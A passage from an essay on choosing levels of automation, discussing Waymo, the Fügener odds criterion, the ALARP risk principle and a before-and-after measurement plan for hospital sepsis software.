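City driving is complex, variable and dangerous, so it would be a poor candidate for full automation by these criteria, yet Waymo has a good record there. The comparison is a little unfair because the criteria are for office and laboratory work, but it exposes a weakness in them. Parasuraman and colleagues advised against high levels of automation in dangerous work partly because a person might have to take over from a failed system without knowing what was going on. That reason does not apply if nobody has to take over. The criteria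 are more accurate about the risk of irregular situations, since the cars have struggled with closed lanes and police hand signals.

Fügener and colleagues offer a criterion that an organisation can measure. Let the odds of being right be p ÷ (1 − p). The system alone is more accurate than a person with its advice when

system's odds ÷ person's odds > share of wrong advice ignored ÷ share of right advice ignored

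On the right side, the top share counts only cases the person would have got right alone, and the bottom share counts only cases they would have got wrong. If the system is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, the left side is 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25. If the person ignores 80% of the wrong advice and 40% of the right advice, the right side is 2, so the organisation should automate. If the person learned to ignore only 30% of the right advice, the right side would rise to 2.67 and the organisation should keep the person. Small differences in behaviour can therefore reverse the choice, and a rubric based only on the task would not account for them.

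### The "as low as reasonably practicable" framework

Neither kind of criterion determines how much risk is acceptable. Taddeo and colleagues suggest adapting a principle from safety engineering, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British safety practice, this means reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose an extra check costs a hospital $20,000 a year and prevents $15,000 worth of harm. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the check, but ALARP would probably require it, because the cost is not grossly higher than the benefit.

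Under ALARP, an organisation would compare the proposed level of automation with safer alternatives, such as a narrower envelope or having a person handle the hard cases. For a taxi company, keeping its cars off freeways would make trips longer and more expensive. To justify allowing freeway driving, the company would have to argue that the added time and expense were grossly out of proportion to the danger to road workers. Taddeo and colleagues add that the acceptable risk should be lower when the decisions matter more.

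They also say that the framework would not be enough without further policy, guidance and training. One obstacle is that governments have yet to agree on risk thresholds for AI, whereas nuclear regulators inherited accepted ones from the Cold War (*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, 2025). A deeper difficulty is that ALARP needs an estimate of the risk, which is hard to get for an unpredictable system. An organisation can't reasonably claim that a risk is as low as practicable if it has never measured how the system fails.

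### What to measure before and after

Suppose the hospital wants to let its sepsis software start treatment without waiting for a doctor's approval. It should take the same measurements before and after the change:

| Measurement | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cases | Give doctors and software the same cases several times, with small changes of wording | Repeat with the new version and after each major update |
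| Spread between users | Compare doctors' overrides and results on the same cases | Compare the nurses who enter the data and the doctors who handle exceptions |
| Seeded failures | Insert known errors and count how many the doctors catch | Insert them again after some months, including some sudden shutdowns |
| Scored forecasts | Write down the expected error rate for each kind of case | Compare the forecasts with the results |

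Variation between users still needs measuring after doctors stop making the routine decisions, because discretion can move to whoever supplies the inputs, as it moved to prosecutors under the sentencing guidelines.

Seeded failures are the best way to find out whether people still notice errors, but somebody has to stop each one before it reaches a patient. If doctors catch 80% of them, the hospital needs about 64 seeded failures to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. It should spread them over many weeks and many doctors, because people who see failures frequently tend to handle them better than they would in normal work. It should also include both failures in which the software stops and failures in which it keeps running but gives a plausible wrong answer.

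A Brier score alone is not enough to judge forecasts of rare failures. If the hospital forecasts a 2% error rate and the true rate is 5%, its average score will be 0.0484, barely worse than the 0.0475 for a correct forecast. The difference is much clearer in the error count, because the hospital would expect 20 errors in 1,000 cases and get about 50. The hospital should compare the number of errors with the forecast for each kind of case, and also record how much harm each error did.

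If possible, the hospital should first raise the level of automation on a few randomly chosen wards. Comparing them with the other wards over the same months would separate the effect of the added automation from the effects of changes in patients or workload, which wasn't possible in the Polish colonoscopy study.
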